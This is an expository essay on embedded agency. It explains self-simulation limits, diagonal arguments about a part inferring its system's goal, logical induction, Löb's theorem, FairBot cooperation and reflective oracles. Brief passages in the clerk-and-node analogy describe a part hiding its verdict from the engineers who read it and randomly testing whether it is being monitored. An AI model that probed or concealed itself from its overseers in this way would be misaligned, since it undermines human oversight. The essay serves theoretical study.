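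A program cannot in general compute its own output in advance, even if it has its own text. Suppose a predictor could take any program's text and always report the program's output in fewer steps than the program needs to produce it. Somebody could then write a program that obtains its own text, runs the predictor on it and outputs the opposite of what the predictor reports. The predictor finishes first, because its run is only one stage of the program's, but its prediction is wrong. It can avoid the error only by never finishing, in which case the program never finishes either.

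Many programs allow a shortcut. If a program counts to a billion and then prints 7, a reader can see the result without counting. But no shortcut can work for every program, including those that use it. If the clerk's only way to learn what she will decide about a difficult form is to go through her own reasoning, she won't know until she has decided.

The contrarian also gives a shorter proof of Rice's theorem. Suppose a program runs the goal checker on its own text. If the checker reports that the program will heat the room, the program leaves the heating off; otherwise, it heats the room. The checker is wrong about this program, just as the clerk is wrong about the lamp.

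### A universe that simulates itself

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) applies Kleene's theorem to an entire universe. The simulation hypothesis is the idea that our universe is a program running on somebody's computer. Wolpert asks whether that computer could be inside our universe, so that we are running the simulation we are in.

He divides a universe into a computer and its environment. He makes two assumptions, without claiming that either holds for the actual universe. One is that a computer could calculate how the universe changes over time. The other is that the universe contains a computer able to run any program, which starts with only the program in its memory and then reads the data from its surroundings. Let *w*₀ be the state of the environment at the start, and let *g*(Δ*t*, *w*₀, *n*) be the state of the whole universe after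 a time Δ*t* if the computer starts with program *n*. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program *n*\* such that, for every *w*₀,

$$\text{output of } n^* \text{ on } w_0 = g(\Delta t, w_0, n^*)$$

Given the state of its environment, this program eventually prints the complete state of the universe at time Δ*t*, including the state of the computer running it. The equation is Kleene's theorem with *g* in place of *f*. So a part can calculate the exact state of the whole it belongs to without contradiction.

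A computer can calculate the state of the universe it belongs to at a given moment, but Wolpert proved that it finishes only after that moment has passed. Suppose it finished calculating the state at time Δ*t* by Δ*t* itself. Its memory at that time would hold a full description of the universe, which includes both the environment and that same memory. A description of both is longer than a description of the memory alone, so the memory would have to be longer than itself.

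A computer that simulates itself may not learn much about itself by doing so. In one of Wolpert's examples, which he considers a mild form of cheating, a computer reads the state of its environment, does nothing but count until time Δ*t*, and then calculates what the environment must have done in the meantime. It can easily report its own state at Δ*t* because it was only counting. This procedure satisfies the definition of self-simulation. In a more elaborate version, the computer calculates one state of the universe after another, always a step behind.

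This is of limited use to a part that is smaller than its whole. The computer has to print the entire state of its environment, so Wolpert lets it add as much memory as it needs, while the environment stays finite. The computer ends up holding more information than everything around it, which Emmy could never do. Wolpert does allow the "universe" to be a simplified description of part of a real one, so a smaller computer might simulate such a description of itself and its surroundings, provided the description changes by a fixed rule of its own.

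Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can tell which universes are able to simulate themselves. Some might simulate themselves correctly up to a certain time and then go wrong, so the people inside the simulation and the people running it would have the same history only until then. He concludes that we can never be sure that we aren't in this situation. That goes further than the theorem, which rules out a general method for all universes but not a proof about a particular one.

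Wolpert also argues in the paper that the inhabitants of a perfect simulation could not discover by any experiment that they were in one. They would not notice even if the program ran in encrypted form and its owners had lost the key, so that nobody outside could easily read the results. In that case, the owners' reasons for running the program might leave no trace inside it. The inhabitants would then be ignorant of those reasons because they lacked evidence, not because of self-reference.

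### Levin's conjecture and the diagonal argument

Levin's guess for Musing Mind was that a theorem like Gödel's would keep a subsystem from understanding "anything" about the larger system's goals. Taken literally, this is too strong even for his own example. The node in the cat network knows that picking out eyes brings reward. If the node is right that the network has a goal, it already knows a little about that goal.

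No theorem can rule out a node inferring its network's goal merely because the node is part of the network. Imagine a universe with just four histories. The network is trying to recognise either cats or dogs, and one of its nodes is set up to answer either "is it cats?" or "is it dogs?". Each history is one combination of goal and question, and the node answers correctly in all four. This universe contains no contradiction, and in it the node weakly infers the network's goal under Wolpert's definitions.

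Weak inference is much less than understanding, since a node can answer "cats" correctly without having any idea what a cat is. But this gap has no obvious connection with Gödel's theorem. Gödel's unprovable sentence refers to what the system itself can prove, as do the sentences behind Löb's theorem, a later result about when a system can prove that its own proofs are correct. "This network recognises cats" does not refer to anything the node concludes.

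Diagonal arguments show that there is always something the part cannot correctly infer. They apply to the whole's goal only if that goal depends on the part's verdict in a way that makes the verdict wrong. Suppose a clerk writes on a board what she thinks her firm is pursuing. Her managers read it and pursue market share whenever she writes "profit", and profit whenever she writes "market share". If she can give only those two answers, she is always wrong about the firm's goal.

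But she could work out the managers' trick within a few months, and if she can write a longer answer, she can put "whichever of the two I don't name". The managers would need a new trick to make that false as well. She can also learn the lamp's pattern. After twenty wrong predictions in a row, the best explanation is that the lamp does the opposite of whatever she writes. If contradicting her counts as its goal, she has inferred the goal correctly, but she still can't write a correct prediction on the board about whether it will light up tonight.

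A whole could also keep its goal fixed and change only how it expresses that goal, depending on what the part reports. Suppose the firm is an insurer, and whenever the clerk writes "insurer" on the board, the managers send her only tax forms for a month. Her verdict is true, so there is no contradiction, but all the evidence she then receives counts against it. She can protect herself by keeping her verdict off the board, or by giving less weight to forms that arrive after she has announced one. A node cannot keep its verdict private if its engineers can read its every value. It might do better to report a probability than a yes or no, since a report of fifty-fifty makes no definite claim for the whole to contradict.

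Wolpert's theorem about pairs is probably the closest to the result Levin had in mind. If the network contains a monitor that can infer the node's answer, and the monitor and the node are distinguishable, then the node cannot infer the monitor's answer. If that answer determines whether the network should look for cats or dogs, the node cannot infer the network's goal. But if the monitor only records the node's performance, the theorem doesn't rule out the node inferring the goal. Engineers normally choose a network's goal before they train it, and they don't change it because of one node's output.

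Diagonal arguments apply to membership, which Levin hoped mathematics might reveal, as much as they do to goals. A firm could dismiss any clerk who writes on her board that she works there and keep every clerk who writes that she doesn't. All its clerks would then be wrong about whether they belong to it, but only because the firm deliberately arranged this.

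## How can a bounded reasoner form beliefs about computations it cannot finish?

Suppose the firm gives the clerk its complete rulebook, which determines what it will do with every possible form. She may still not know whether it will pay a particular claim, because applying the rules to that claim could take longer than she has. This is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a person knows but that she has not worked out.

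*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty with the example of an observer who knows what program a computer is running. She may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see, in which case she has to look at the coin. Or she may be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and she hasn't computed that digit, which she can do just by thinking.

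*Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began, points out that an agent could even know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of her universe and still be unable to work out most of what happens in it. So Emmy might be able to store the correct hypothesis about her world after all, if it is short enough, but she could not tell what it predicts.

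### Why ordinary probability leaves no room for this

If statement A implies statement B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose A is "1 + 1 = 2" and B is "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic and follows from any statement, so anyone who is certain of A must also be certain of B. If B is false, she must give it a probability of zero. She can never give it the 10 per cent that most people would. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace the complaint about it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

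The usual argument for the laws of probability has the same flaw. Anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose the clerk sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has already computed the digit and found a 7 can buy the ticket and be certain to win 90 cents, so by this standard the clerk would count as irrational merely because the bookmaker computed the digit first.

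According to MIRI, if a bounded reasoner starts with inconsistent probabilities and corrects them with each new proof, her beliefs can swing wildly without settling on reasonable estimates. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with every consequence of a rich enough mathematical theory, so her starting point would contain no correct hypothesis.

### Löb's theorem and the five-dollar bill

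Perhaps the clerk could do without probabilities and act only on what she can prove. This works badly when the proofs are about herself, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable" in some fixed system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Then

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

In words, if the system can prove that a proof of P would guarantee the truth of P, then it can prove P.

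The theorem is surprising because anyone who trusts the system should, it seems, accept "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, as an example. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If the system could prove that any proof of the hypothesis would be correct, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the false hypothesis. A consistent system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

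Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how this can ruin a decision. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Its program spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The universe is a second program, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent has the text of both programs, so it seems certain to end up with ten dollars.

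Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof that the search is long enough to find.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. It gets five dollars, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the ten. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
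5. A proof of P would therefore make P true. Since this reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, the agent's proof system can carry it out.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The mistake is in the agent's design, which treats a logical "if" as an answer to what *would* happen. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. More time to think doesn't help, since the agent takes the five only if its search is long enough.

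They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the ten only by default. An agent that acts on the first proof it finds about both bills could take either one, depending on the order of its search. Trying short proofs first would help in a universe this simple. But if the universe's program were long and complicated, a genuine proof would have to work through the program for both actions, while a spurious proof can skip the action that the agent doesn't take.

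This kind of reasoning could also stop a part from experimenting. If the clerk can prove that she stamps every signed form, she can also prove that if she leaves one unstamped, the firm will collapse. If she takes that as a warning, she will never leave one unstamped, so she will never find out that the firm would survive.

### Bounded agents that read each other's programs

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, so one might expect the problem to disappear for agents with limited resources. Critch proved a version that applies to them too. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Suppose the system can prove that, for every *k*,

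$$\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)$$

Then it can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The limit *f*(*k*) has to grow fast enough to allow for overhead, because a proof that another proof exists is usually longer than the original proof. Critch estimates that in a well-designed system it is longer only by a constant factor, in which case any *f* that grows faster than log *k* is sufficient.

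His proof uses a self-referential statement ψ(*k*), which is equivalent to "if ψ(*k*) has a short proof, then *p*(*k*)". Suppose ψ(*k*) has a short proof. The system can then prove both ψ(*k*) and that this short proof exists, and together these give a proof of *p*(*k*) within the limit *f*(*k*). By the starting assumption, *p*(*k*) is then true. So a short proof of ψ(*k*) would imply *p*(*k*). Since that implication is equivalent to ψ(*k*), the system has proved ψ(*k*) for all large *k* at once. Applying this general proof to a particular *k* adds only the roughly log *k* characters needed to write *k* down. Therefore ψ(*k*) has a short proof, and *p*(*k*) follows.

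Critch applied the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. In Critch's version, the players are programs that can read each other's text. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

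When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, the two programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. This is surprising because each search seems to depend on the other's result, so both should fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and he says that none of them reached the right answer by valid reasoning. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that the programs cooperate. If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes *p*(*k*) true. The bounded theorem then implies that *p*(*k*) is true for all large enough *k*.

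Earlier programs of this kind cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so they defected if the other program's code differed by even a comment. Critch's result also covers pairs of different programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and searches far enough given the length of the other's code. An opponent that defects cannot exploit FairBot, because FairBot will find no proof that the opponent cooperates.

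So two components of a system can sometimes predict each other without running each other's programs. Running them would never end, because each component would have to simulate the other simulating it. This doesn't conflict with Wolpert's theorem that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other, because neither FairBot has to answer a question that would make its answer conflict with the other's.

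Critch's limit applies to the length of the proof, not the time needed to find it. An agent could not try every text of a thousand characters, since 50 symbols allow about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ of them. Work on such agents continues under the name "open-source game theory". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a 2019 journal version of Critch's theorem and a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell on surprises and problems in the field.

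### A market in mathematical statements

An agent that searches for a proof of a statement learns nothing about the statement until the search succeeds. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a method that gives sensible probabilities in the meantime. They start with a deductive process, which produces a growing list of proved statements. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

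The reasoner publishes a probability for each statement every day, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices. If the reasoner gives a statement 75 per cent on day *n*, it has to buy or sell shares in that statement for 75 cents each. A share is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.

The traders in this market are also programs. Each day, a trader produces a strategy that turns the history of prices into orders to buy and sell. It has to produce the strategy efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders also have to change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot make it switch from buying a thousand shares to selling a thousand.

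Many statements remain unsettled for a long time, so it is not obvious what a trader's shares are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of marking statements true or false that fits, by simple logic, what the deductive process has proved so far. Each such assignment W gives a value to everything the trader has bought and sold. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

$$\left\{\, W\!\left(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\right) : n \ge 1,\ W \text{ fits the list on day } n \right\}$$

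has a lower limit but no upper limit, where *T*ᵢ is the trader's order on day *i*, including the cash it pays or receives. In other words, its possible losses are finite and its possible gains are not.

Suppose the reasoner always sells "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the statement on day 10, the trader never loses more than five dollars, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Ten shares of one statement at 20 cents and ten shares of another at 30 cents cost five dollars. Once the process proves that at least one of the two statements is true, the shares are together worth at least ten dollars.

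*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, defines a logical inductor as a computable reasoning process that no efficient trader can exploit. This is a weaker version of the Dutch book test. A bookmaker who has already computed a digit of π can still win a bet against the reasoner, but nobody can win an unlimited amount with a quick method.

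### Why such a market can exist

It is not obvious that any reasoner could pass this test, because the prices have to account for the trades and the trades depend on the prices. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 or above makes money at every price. The continuity rule excludes this trader, since a continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between.

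Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, extends this argument to many statements at once. For any single trader, an algorithm can therefore calculate prices at which that trader has no worthwhile trade.

The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day. It first gives each one a budget, because otherwise one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's gains. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so the algorithm sets each day's prices to prevent the combined trader from doing so. Every step is a finite calculation, so a computer could in principle run the whole procedure.

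### A distant digit of π

The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Suppose that on day *n* the reasoner has to assign a probability to the statement "the digit of π at position Ack(*n*, *n*) is a 7". The statement is easy to write down but infeasible to check for all but the smallest *n*.

If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell one share of each new statement. A thousand shares would bring in 300 dollars, and if a tenth of the statements are true, the trader would eventually pay out only 100 dollars. By repeating this and capping the number of open bets, the trader could gain without limit. A buyer could do the same if the price stayed at 5 cents. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents.

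This argument assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out days on which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. If such a method existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would come to reflect it. The deductive process computes each digit much later, and the price of the statement about that digit then goes to zero or one dollar.

### What logical inductors learn

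The same kind of argument proves most of the other guarantees. If the prices failed to reflect a pattern that a fast program could find, a trader could profit from it forever.

If an efficient program lists one theorem after another, a logical inductor's probability for the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, even if the proofs get longer so fast that the deductive process falls further and further behind. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved conjectures after checking enough of them. In another of their examples, a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. A logical inductor learns to expect one of the three on each new input and to give them probabilities that add up to 1, even when it can't predict which one will occur.

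Logical inductors also learn about their own current beliefs. One example is the statement "on day *n*, the inductor gives this conjecture a probability above 70 per cent". The inductor learns to give this statement, on day *n* itself, a probability close to 1 if it is true and close to 0 if it is false, unless the conjecture's probability is too close to 70 per cent to tell.

A logical inductor can therefore cope with a version of the clerk's lamp in which the lamp lights exactly when the probability written down for its lighting is below 50 per cent. The inductor would write numbers closer and closer to 50, until no quick method could tell whether the next one would be above or below it. The proportion of evenings on which the lamp lit would keep returning to about half. The inductor still couldn't say whether the lamp would light tonight, but its probabilities would no longer be predictably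 too high or too low.

The guarantee about future beliefs is that a logical inductor comes to expect no predictable change in its own opinion. Its probability for a statement today approaches the average of the probabilities that it expects to have on a given later day. Roughly, it also satisfies

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

If the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 95 per cent sure of φ, its confidence in φ under that supposition is already at least about 95 per cent, however low its confidence is otherwise.

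Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving that its proofs are reliable, except about statements it can already prove. A logical inductor can trust its future self without such a proof, because traders would profit if it didn't. It can also learn when not to trust its future self. Suppose φ is "my probability for φ next month will be below 50 per cent". If that probability turns out to be 50 per cent or more, φ is false, and a logical inductor learns to take this into account. This is one reason the formula above is only approximate. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at *p* with a gradual one.

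### Estimating what the whole will do

Suppose the clerk has slowly worked through a thousand claims and found that 930 must be refused under the firm's rules. She has no time to work through the many claims that remain. If the rate of refusals stays the same and no quick test picks out the claims that the firm will pay, a logical inductor's probability of refusal will approach 93 per cent. If claims from one town are always refused, the inductor will learn that too, even if nobody can prove it in general.

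The rulebook also lets her use Levin's test to collect evidence about the firm's goal from situations that never arise. She can estimate what the rules would make the firm do if someone blocked a slot, without finishing the calculation. Before she had the rulebook, she had to block a slot and wait to see whether the firm found another way to correct her.

Some questions about the earlier goal of eventually bringing a room to 20 degrees can never be settled. Suppose a program never achieves this goal, but no proof exists that it never will. A logical inductor will never be certain that the room won't reach 20 degrees, because "it will reach 20 degrees eventually" contradicts nothing that the deductive process will ever prove. But for any computable time limit, the inductor will come to assign almost no probability to the room reaching 20 degrees within that limit. Similarly, it learns not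 to expect its own axioms to yield a contradiction in any proof up to a given length, but it never becomes certain that no contradiction exists.

A part usually has to learn from signals as well as from calculation, and logical inductors can do both. In the limit, they give every sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability it has under the universal prior, the weighting of programs by length that AIXI uses. So the clerk could use the same method for the rulebook and the forms.

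### How much this helps a real part

These guarantees concern the long run. If someone replaced all of a logical inductor's probabilities with zeros on the 23rd day, or on any finite number of days, it would still be a logical inductor. The theory therefore guarantees nothing about the clerk's beliefs on any particular day, or within her career. She is also most interested in one question about one firm, while the theorems about timely learning concern infinite sequences of similar questions.

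Even a correct logical inductor can look badly wrong for long periods. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of π decides whether the statements in a block are all true or all false. The right probability for each statement is 50 per cent, but after a block of a billion true statements, nearly every statement to which the reasoner gave that probability has turned out to be true. A firm that changed its policy at rare and unpredictable moments would cause the clerk the same trouble.

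The algorithm's practical limits are just as serious. Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical because it uses its resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast its beliefs improve. It also gets more computing power each day, which a cell or a clerk does not. And it cannot decide what to think about, so it could spend its time on number theory when a clerk needs to know about tomorrow's forms.

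In the discussion under the forum edition of *Embedded World-Models*, one commenter argued that a theory of this type cannot guide a real agent. Such a theory defines good reasoning by comparison with every strategy an agent could run, but no agent could run the procedure that makes the comparison. The algorithm in *Logical Induction*, for instance, takes longer than polynomial time to compete with all polynomial-time traders. The commenter did not accept that real agents approximate such a procedure. A strong chess player does not approximate the rule "consult every chess player and weight their moves by past results", even if she often makes the same moves.

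Another participant replied that searching every possible game of chess is also an impractical ideal, yet looking a few moves ahead and judging the resulting position works well. The first commenter answered that one ideal can have many approximations, and the ideal does not explain why some are good and others bad. That seems right about designing agents, but the theorem still matters for what a part can know, because it proves that a computable reasoner can have sensible beliefs about calculations it has not finished, including ones that involve itself.

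Logical induction does not solve the five-and-ten problem. It assigns probabilities and does not choose actions, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim that it gives reasonable answers about impossible situations. Ordinary probability already has this difficulty. If the agent knows that it will take the five, the probability that it takes the ten is zero, and the probability of a payoff given that it takes the ten is

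$$P(\text{payoff} \mid \text{ten}) = \frac{P(\text{payoff and ten})}{P(\text{ten})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

Suppose an agent chooses between five dollars and ten, and its logical inductor has learned that it almost always takes the five. To estimate what taking the ten would pay, the inductor has to condition on an action it considers very unlikely, which means dividing one tiny probability by another. The resulting estimate can be bad, and traders can't correct it by betting on what the ten would pay, because the agent never takes the ten and the bet is never settled. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant still listed reasoning about actions that one can prove one will not take among the main open problems of decision theory.

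The clerk can avoid part of the difficulty by rolling dice, as she did when she tested whether anyone was monitoring her. If she actually leaves one form in twenty unstamped, that action has a nonzero probability, and she can see what follows. But this method requires her to make some mistakes, and she cannot use it to test an action that would get her dismissed.

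## How can an agent include itself among its hypotheses about the world?

So far, the clerk's hypotheses have described the firm but not her. She compared an insurer with a tax office as an outsider would. A complete hypothesis about the firm would also describe her and how she forms her beliefs, because the firm may act on what it expects her to do.

AIXI cannot hold a hypothesis that includes itself, because it is uncomputable and all of its hypotheses are computable. For the same reason, if two AIXIs meet, each starts out giving the truth about its surroundings a probability of zero.

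The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer named the missing property in 1993. A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the agent's actual environment. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of hypotheses that includes worlds whose agents reason with that same set.

### What a learner loses without a grain of truth

Let μ be the true environment and *w*(μ) its prior probability. Let ξ be the learner's overall prediction, which averages all her hypotheses by their weights. Then for every history *x*,

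$$\xi(x) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$$

because ξ(*x*) is a sum of positive terms and the right-hand side is one of them.

This inequality limits how often she can be badly wrong. Suppose the firm's behaviour is deterministic, so that μ gives the actual history a probability of 1, and the clerk's prior for μ was 1/1,000. The probabilities she gives each form as it arrives must then multiply to at least 1/1,000. She can give the next form a probability of one half or less at most nine times in her life, because a tenth time would bring the product down to 1/1,024 or lower.

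David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962. If the prior has a grain of truth, then with probability 1 the learner's predictions about the whole future approach the true probabilities. This holds even if the environment keeps changing and contains other agents that are learning. But if *w*(μ) is zero, the inequality only guarantees that ξ(*x*) is not negative. The learner may still do well, for instance if a false hypothesis is close enough to the truth, but nothing limits the number of her mistakes.

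Small sets of hypotheses with a grain of truth are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player thinks the other follows a policy of the form "cooperate until round *t*, or until I defect, and then defect forever", with *t* unknown. Each player's best reply is to cooperate until she thinks the other is about to defect, and to defect from then on. That reply has the same form, so each player's actual policy is on the other's list of hypotheses. But if the list also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, a player can do better by cooperating again after a defection, and her best reply is then no longer on the list.

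Adding the missing policy to the list does not repair it, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). The other player's beliefs would then have to cover the new policy, which changes her best reply, and that reply may be missing from the first player's list. A solution has to be a fixed point, a set of hypotheses that already contains the best replies of agents whose beliefs are drawn from it.

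### Adding the agent's actions to the data

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the most direct way to make AIXI part of the world it models. Ordinary AIXI predicts only its percepts, the observations and rewards it receives. Their variant, joint AIXI, treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and applies the universal prior to all of it.

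In ordinary AIXI, a program gains weight only by predicting percepts well. In joint AIXI, it also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, so a program that is right about the environment can lose weight relative to one that better predicts those actions.

Wyeth and Hutter considered an environment that repeats each of the agent's actions, 0 or 1, back to it as a percept. They proved that for some series of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct percepts falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI has the copying environment among its hypotheses, so the probability it assigns to the same percepts never falls below a fixed positive number.

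Wyeth and Hutter picked the actions in this proof to make the predictor fail, and those actions are uncomputable. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a series of actions itself. They also found a partial remedy. Some programs stop producing output, so the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. It is not known whether this also works for environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

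Rescaling also leaves the original difficulty in place, since joint AIXI's own behaviour is still not among the things it considers possible.

### Reflective oracles

A more thorough solution changes what the hypotheses can compute. Computer scientists often study uncomputable problems by giving programs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A halting oracle, for instance, reports whether a given ordinary program ever finishes. But it cannot in general predict programs that consult the oracle themselves, so an agent that used one would again be more powerful than any of its hypotheses.

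Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult it. The programs can also toss coins. A question consists of a program *M*, which must be certain to finish and output 0 or 1, and a fraction *p*. It asks, roughly, "is the probability that *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The oracle *O* is *reflective* if, for every such question,

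$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1 \text{ for certain}$$

$$P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0 \text{ for certain}$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer and may choose at random.

The exception for ties makes the definition consistent. Suppose a program, like the clerk's lamp, queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1, which would make *q* = 1 and 1 − *q* = 0, a contradiction. If 1 − *q* were below one half, the oracle would have to answer 0, which would make *q* = 0 and 1 − *q* = 1, also a contradiction. So *q* must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time,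 and because this is a tie, the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle obeys the rules for all questions at once.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each knows the other's source code, they cannot both predict the other's choice correctly, because whichever is about to lose would switch. If each tries to run the other's program, neither ever finishes.

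With a reflective oracle, each player needs to ask only one question. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. Each player describes a test program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{heads}) - u(\text{tails}) + 1}{2}$$

where *u* is the player's chance of winning with that choice. This is above one half exactly when heads is the better choice. The player asks the oracle whether it is above one half, and chooses heads if the answer is 1.

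Player 1 wins with heads if player 2 also chooses heads, so *u*(heads) is *s*₂ and *u*(tails) is 1 − *s*₂. The formula then comes to *s*₂ for player 1 and 1 − *s*₁ for player 2. If *s*₂ were above one half, the oracle's answer would make player 1 always choose heads, so *s*₁ would be 1. Player 2's value would then be 0, so she would always choose tails and *s*₂ would be 0, a contradiction. If *s*₂ were below one half, player 1 would always choose tails, player 2 would always choose heads, and *s*₂ would be 1, also a contradiction. So *s*₂ must be one half, and by similar reasoning so must *s*₁.

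Each player now has a correct belief about the probability that the other will choose each side, but neither can predict which side the other will choose. So this result is compatible with Wolpert's theorem that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other's answers.

Both playing heads half the time is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, for example, both would go left under one reflective oracle and both would go right under another, so they avoid a collision by consulting the same one.

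Here a world is a single program, and the agents are parts of it with no special status, whereas game theory normally starts from a list of the players.

### A set of hypotheses that contains its own believers

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for agents that learn over time. Their set of hypotheses contains every environment that a coin-tossing program can compute with a fixed reflective oracle. Some of these programs never finish, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. The oracle assigns the missing part to one output or another, so every program yields a complete hypothesis.

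Two results together let the agent include itself among its hypotheses. The weighted average of all the hypotheses is also in the set, and the oracle is enough to compute a best policy for each environment in the set. If the agent has two actions, it asks the oracle which has the higher expected value, as the players did in matching pennies. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are equally good.

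An agent that acts on the average of all the hypotheses can therefore be computed with the same oracle as the hypotheses. A world that contains several such agents is one of the hypotheses, and each agent gives that world positive probability. The hypotheses also include every computable environment.

No program can answer every question put to the oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at each answer that converges on the right one. The program can't compute how close each guess is.

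Their program searches for consistent answers. At stage *k* it has provisional answers to the first *k* questions, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps and checks whether the results contradict its answers. If they do, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Otherwise it moves on to the next question. Only finitely many answers are possible at each stage, so it changes each answer only finitely often, though it cannot detect when it has made the last change.

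### When does a grain of truth lead to good decisions?

Accurate predictions do not always lead to good decisions, because an agent learns only about what happens to it. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing what game they are in. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two rounds in three. Player 1 could win every round by always playing heads, and player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads.

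Neither ever finds this out, because each started with a dogmatic prior, which gives a very high probability to receiving zero reward forever after any departure from its routine. Both have a grain of truth, and both learn to predict correctly what happens while they keep to their routines.

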